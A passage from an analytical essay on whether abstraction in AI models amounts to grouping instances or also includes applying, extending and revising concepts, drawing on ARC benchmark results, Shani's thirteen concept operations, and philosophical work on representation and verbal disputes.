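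### Effort, rival rules and people

Beger, Yi and Mitchell mostly used low-effort settings because testing five uses multiplies the cost. Reasoning clearly helps, since Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five uses on 37.6 percent of the public puzzles with thinking and 21.8 percent without it. Higher settings might well improve the scores further.

A few demonstrations usually fit more than one rule, which mostly affects classification. The benchmark marks a pair as invalid if it breaks the designer's rule, even if it follows another rule that fits the demonstrations equally well. This may partly explain why the hardest invalid pairs were those with mistakes made by people, who often have a related rule in mind. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 8 percent of these on the public puzzles and 47 percent on the new ones. The ambiguity also affects definition. When the researchers tested the models' programs on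 more varied grids, like the wider version of the gray-cell puzzle, accuracy fell to roughly 3 percent, though few people would have guessed those broader rules either.

Nobody has given people the full set of tests, so the claim that models fall short of human understanding here needs human results. For the new puzzles, the team only checked that at least one member other than the puzzle's author could produce the correct output grid. People got 73 percent of the ConceptARC grids right. If they had the same chance on each of five independent tests, they would pass all five about 21 percent of the time, no better than MiniMax M2.5 did on the public puzzles. Real people would probably do better, because someone who has understood a puzzle can keep the rule in mind from one test to the next.

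### Newer puzzles and newer models

The models in all three studies are now well behind the best ones. Chollet and colleagues have also released two harder versions of ARC. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the original, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the organisation that runs the tests, includes these scores from October and November 2026:

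| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Smaller systems have improved quickly too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24 percent in the 2025 round of the annual competition, where programs run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in 2026 and that the winner reached 91.25 percent.

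*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry that works much like the solver that runs its own program. Several agents separately write and test programs for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and another component inspects and revises their answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents test their guesses about the rules with short series of actions and record which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

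The last two models in the table are good at the puzzles but poor at the games, where a player has to find a rule by experiment and keep using it. Earlier in 2026 even the strongest models had this problem. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for the two models. It calls one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", meaning that a model could be right about what an action did but wrong about how the game worked.

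Some of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the way the test handled memory. OpenAI found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model's earlier reasoning stayed available and long conversations were condensed (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best score was 62.7 percent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when its reasoning carried over between requests. These results make it more likely that separate conversations also lowered the scores in *PotARCin*.

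GPT-6 Astra also used a rule in several ways within a single game. It wrote down the game's mechanics as compact symbolic rules and used them to plan its moves. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. In another set-up, it could run code and wrote small programs for a maze game with moving guards, including one that checked its predictions against what happened. These uses cover stating a rule, applying it and noticing when it fails. The results can't replace the five tests in *PotARCin*, because the games have fixed, deterministic rules and don't directly test whether a player can repair a broken example or run a rule backwards. But given these results, we shouldn't assume that the best current models would fail those tests as often as GPT-5.4 did.

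## Whether the further abilities belong to abstraction or are separate

A model that groups puzzles correctly but can't apply their rules may lack an abstraction, or it may have one and lack some other ability. Premise 3 of the argument rules out the second possibility, because it requires an abstraction to extend to new cases, suggest hypotheses and show what follows. A critic can object that this uses one word for several abilities. Shanahan and Mitchell explicitly call "abstraction" an umbrella term for a cluster of operations. That usage is fine, but someone who lacks one of the abilities it covers may still have the others in full.

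### Thirteen operations on a concept

Shani keeps these abilities apart. The full list has thirteen operations, illustrated here with the concept of a zebra:

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | Keeping the stripes that zebras share and dropping where each one lives |
| Analogy | Seeing that horse is to zebra as dog is to wolf |
| Categorisation | Counting a new animal at the zoo as a zebra |
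| Communication | Making a listener think of zebras by saying "zebra" |
| Composition | Building the concept from "horse" and "stripes" |
| Contextualisation | Understanding "zebra crossing" |
| Discrimination | Telling a zebra from a horse |
| Generalisation | Applying the concept to an unfamiliar subspecies |
| Grounding | Connecting the concept to how real zebras feel and smell |
| Inference | Concluding that an animal eats plants because it is a zebra |
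| Learning | Acquiring the concept from picture books |
| Revision | Finding out that the okapi, despite its stripes, is not a zebra |
| Similarity | Judging zebras to be closer to horses than to giraffes |

The operations have different inputs and outputs. Shani writes abstraction as $X^n \to C$, from several instances to a concept, and categorisation as $X \to C$, from one instance to the concept it falls under. Revision takes a concept and some evidence and returns a changed concept. On this scheme, someone who can't work out what zebras eat has a problem with inference, but their abstraction may be good.

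The boundaries are less sharp than the notation suggests. A system that can categorise any animal can also decide whether the concept of a zebra applies to a new one, which Shani counts as generalisation. Shani also defines abstraction as discarding incidental detail "in favor of what generalizes", so choosing which details to drop already requires some idea of the new cases that the concept will have to cover. (Shani doesn't claim that the list is complete or final.)

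Shani's comparison of ten mathematical frameworks gives the critic some support. None of them naturally supports all thirteen operations, and geometry and probability theory support the most, with five each. Information theory, logic, algebra and category theory naturally support abstraction, but only probability theory and optimisation naturally support generalisation, so no framework naturally supports both. Only logic naturally supports inference. But a mind or a network can combine several kinds of mathematics. Shani also rates graphs and category theory as able to support all thirteen operations, though most of the operations have to be derived from simpler structures.

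A vector space that groups concepts by distance can place zebras close to horses, but their closeness doesn't determine which properties of horses also apply to zebras. Zebras eat grass, as horses do, but people don't commonly ride them. Some further procedure has to select the properties that carry over.

Distance can also give the wrong grouping. Shani used nine of the frameworks to sort the same items and compared the results with human categories. People had classed a crowbar as a carpenter's tool, but all four methods based on word vectors put it among the birds. The vector for "crowbar" was close to the one for "crow", and nine of its ten nearest neighbours were birds.

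### Abstraction as a mapping

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, separate abstraction from reasoning more simply. They define abstraction as a function *f* from concrete instances to abstract features. Reasoning is another function, *Re*, which takes an abstract feature and a rule and returns a conclusion. For an instance *c* and a rule *r*, abstract reasoning combines the two:

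$$H(c, r) = Re(f(c), r).$$

In their example, *c* is the binary sum 01000110 + 00011111, or 70 + 31. Abstraction turns it into "binary addition operation", and reasoning then applies the rule for binary addition to get 01100101, or 101.

This can't work if taken literally. The sum 1 + 1 has the same abstract feature and the same rule, so *Re* would have to give 101 for that too. The abstraction has discarded the two numbers, which the reasoning needs. One could repair the definition by making *f* keep the numbers as the values of variables, but then what an abstraction should keep depends on the reasoning it will be used for.

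The benchmark doesn't measure the two functions separately either. Ma and colleagues measure a model's accuracy, then replace the symbols, for example writing A and B for 0 and 1, and measure how far it falls. They treat a small fall as a sign of real abstraction. But both scores come from final answers, so a wrong answer could be a failure of either function. A model that gets everything wrong also shows no fall.

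### Definitions that include transfer

Other definitions include some of the further abilities. Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, collects five features of abstraction from developmental psychology. An abstraction captures what experiences have in common, divides a continuous stream into discrete units, discards information, transfers to new tasks, and combines with other abstractions into more complex ones.

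Wu also built a model in which a kind of grouping produces transfer. The model learns recurring pieces of a sequence and uses a variable to stand for pieces that occur in similar contexts. For example, after "the cat slept" and "the dog slept", such a model could store "the X slept". With more layers of variables, the model's descriptions lost more detail, but it assigned higher probability to new sequences.

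*Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (2023) uses transfer as the test of whether a learner has an abstract concept at all. The test involves two tasks that share no instances but depend on the same concepts. If training on one makes the other easier to learn, the learner has learned more than a surface pattern.

Established usage doesn't settle whether the further abilities belong to abstraction. *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* repeats the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's list of six things that researchers call abstraction, including knowledge of categories, summary representations and the ability to generalise. The list also includes flexible representation, which *On abstraction* explains as the controversial idea that people can apply one summary to many tasks. Flexible representation is close to premise 3, while knowledge of categories is closer to grouping.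 *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* also cites a broad description of abstraction as reducing information so that people can store and retrieve it efficiently, which would cover much of both.

### Whether a grouping has content without uses

A defender of the argument can reply that a representation's uses determine what it abstracts, so we can't decide what it abstracts before considering its uses. On this view, a grouping with no uses isn't a grouping of anything in particular.

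*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes three standards for calling an internal state a representation. Under the first, the state only has to carry information about something. Under the second, the information has to be useful or in a format the system could use. Under the third, the system has to actually use it. If carrying information is enough, one state can represent many things at once. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one would represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture.

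It is also hard to define a mistake without saying what a representation is used for. Suppose a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. The area correctly represents "a face or an outlet" if we consider only the information it carries. It misrepresents the outlet only if its job is to find people. Similarly, the crowbar's cluster could be a group of birds with one mistake or a group of birds and crowbars with none. If the system then predicted that crowbars lay eggs, we would have good reason to say it had mistaken the crowbar for a bird.

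Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a similar point with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and also about the ink the printing factory had. Yetman uses it to find the way but does nothing related to the ink, so it represents only the streets. The use doesn't have to succeed, because someone who gets lost by consistently holding the map the wrong way round still has a map. By this standard, the people who continued a zigzag when the researchers had chosen a V could have had a real abstraction that gave wrong answers.

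None of this proves that a grouping without uses has no content. Yetman presents the conditions as jointly sufficient for representation and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, although the conclusion about the ink seems to require that at least one of them is. Baker and colleagues don't rank their three standards, which they think suit different kinds of research. They also point out that knowing what a state does can leave its content open. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers an attack, but they still debate whether it represents prey or something less specific.

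*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) raises a more general problem, which comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing in this person's past use of "+" determines whether they should answer 125 or 5 to 68 + 57. Saying that they are disposed to add doesn't help, because a sceptic can ask what makes it a disposition to add and not to quus.

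This is a serious objection to the claim that use completely fixes content. But it doesn't help the view that grouping is enough, since a finite list of which cases go together leaves at least as many possible contents open. A weaker version of the reply still holds, in which each further use rules out some of the things a representation might have been about.

### Grouping without use, and use without the intended concept

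If the operations are separate, some systems should be able to group things without being able to use the groups. The people who sorted causal systems reliably but steered them no better than the control group fit this prediction well. The view that use determines content can also account for them. They could use their grouping to recognise new examples and were good at working out causal diagrams, so the grouping had some content, but not enough for them to work out how to steer.

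Barman and colleagues provide a clearer case by asking models to turn word problems into formulas. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The right formula for her income is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. Qwen3-32B found the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. When it applied these formulas to matching problems about other subjects, it got 181 of the 191 right. When the researchers extended the scale of the numbers, it got only 90 right.

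Barman and colleagues consider this a failure to follow the rule reliably. But someone can have the right formula for Janet's income and still make mistakes in long multiplication, so the result fits better with a separate problem in doing the arithmetic. The result is also limited evidence about forming abstractions, because the researchers told the models which quantities to replace with variables.

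A system can also give correct answers without the intended concept. One model found the bottom shape in a stack by comparing how densely the shapes' colours filled their boxes. On Shani's scheme, that model might have abstracted and inferred perfectly well, but with a different concept. If the way a concept is used determines its content, a grid on which the two rules give different answers could show which concept the model had, unlike the puzzle's own test grids.

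In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a procedure for adding numbers digit by digit and asked it to write down every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its steps were correct in only 24 of these. In the other 66, it either added in some other way or recorded the procedure wrongly. Two correct methods of addition give the same answer to every sum, so only the steps can distinguish them. Whether they involve the same concept depends on whether "use" means only a system's answers or also how it reaches them.

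### Three verdicts

These cases leave room for three views of what an abstraction is, which apply the word differently:

| Case | Grouping is abstraction | Grouping is a stage of abstraction | Abstraction comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who sorts grivey things with Brandom's wand | Has an abstraction | Has only a grouping | Has almost none |
| Someone who recognises feedback systems but can't steer them | Has an abstraction | Has only a grouping | Has some |
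| Someone who can also extrapolate, form hypotheses and work out consequences | Has an abstraction | Has an abstraction | Has more |

Anyone who equates abstraction with grouping, as Yu and colleagues do, has to accept "grivey" as an abstraction. They can add a standard for good groups, such as requiring that a summary make the members independent of one another, but that standard concerns what the summary lets someone predict, which is a matter of how the summary is used.

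If grouping is only a stage of abstraction, we have to decide which further uses count and how well a thinker must perform them. Requiring accurate extrapolation, for example, would exclude most of the students who learned the quadratic curve.

Treating abstraction as a matter of degree avoids a cut-off, but there is often no answer to which of two learners has more of it. One may extrapolate a curve well without being able to state its equation, while the other can state the equation but makes mistakes when applying it. This view also conflicts with ordinary usage, in which "animal" is more abstract than "dog" because it leaves out more detail. Knowing that something is a dog supports more inferences than knowing only that it is an animal, so counting uses would make "dog" the more abstract concept. The degrees therefore make more sense as a measure of how well someone has mastered an abstraction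 than of how abstract it is.

With that change, the degree view seems the most useful of the three, because it requires researchers to report what a system can do with a grouping.

### What remains without the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. William James gave the classic example of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on whether "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, or passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people choose a meaning, they have nothing left to argue about. One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the word and see if any disagreement remains.

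If they avoid the word "abstraction", all sides can agree on what the people in the steering experiment could and couldn't do. It is then mostly a verbal question whether those people had an abstraction, and whether inference is part of abstraction or a separate operation on its results. Chalmers adds that verbal questions can still matter when words have strong associations. Readers told that a network has learned abstractions may expect it to handle new cases, which doesn't follow if the researchers measured only its clusters.

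Some of the disagreement remains after the ban, because it is about what experiments will find. If several uses depend on one shared representation, practising one of them should improve the others, and damaging the representation should harm them all. In Ross's experiment with invented diseases, choosing treatments changed how people diagnosed. But the network that answered two-step questions already knew a fact on its own and still had to learn it again before it could use it as a second step. So the uses may be connected in some learners and separate in others.

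The two sides also disagree about whether good enough grouping produces the other abilities. If forming a concept is just clustering in a sufficiently abstract space, better clusters should lead to better transfer and inference without separate training. If something more is necessary, those abilities should sometimes keep improving after the clusters have stopped changing. They did in the larger network trained on two-step questions, although its clusters might still have been improving in a way the cohesion score didn't measure.
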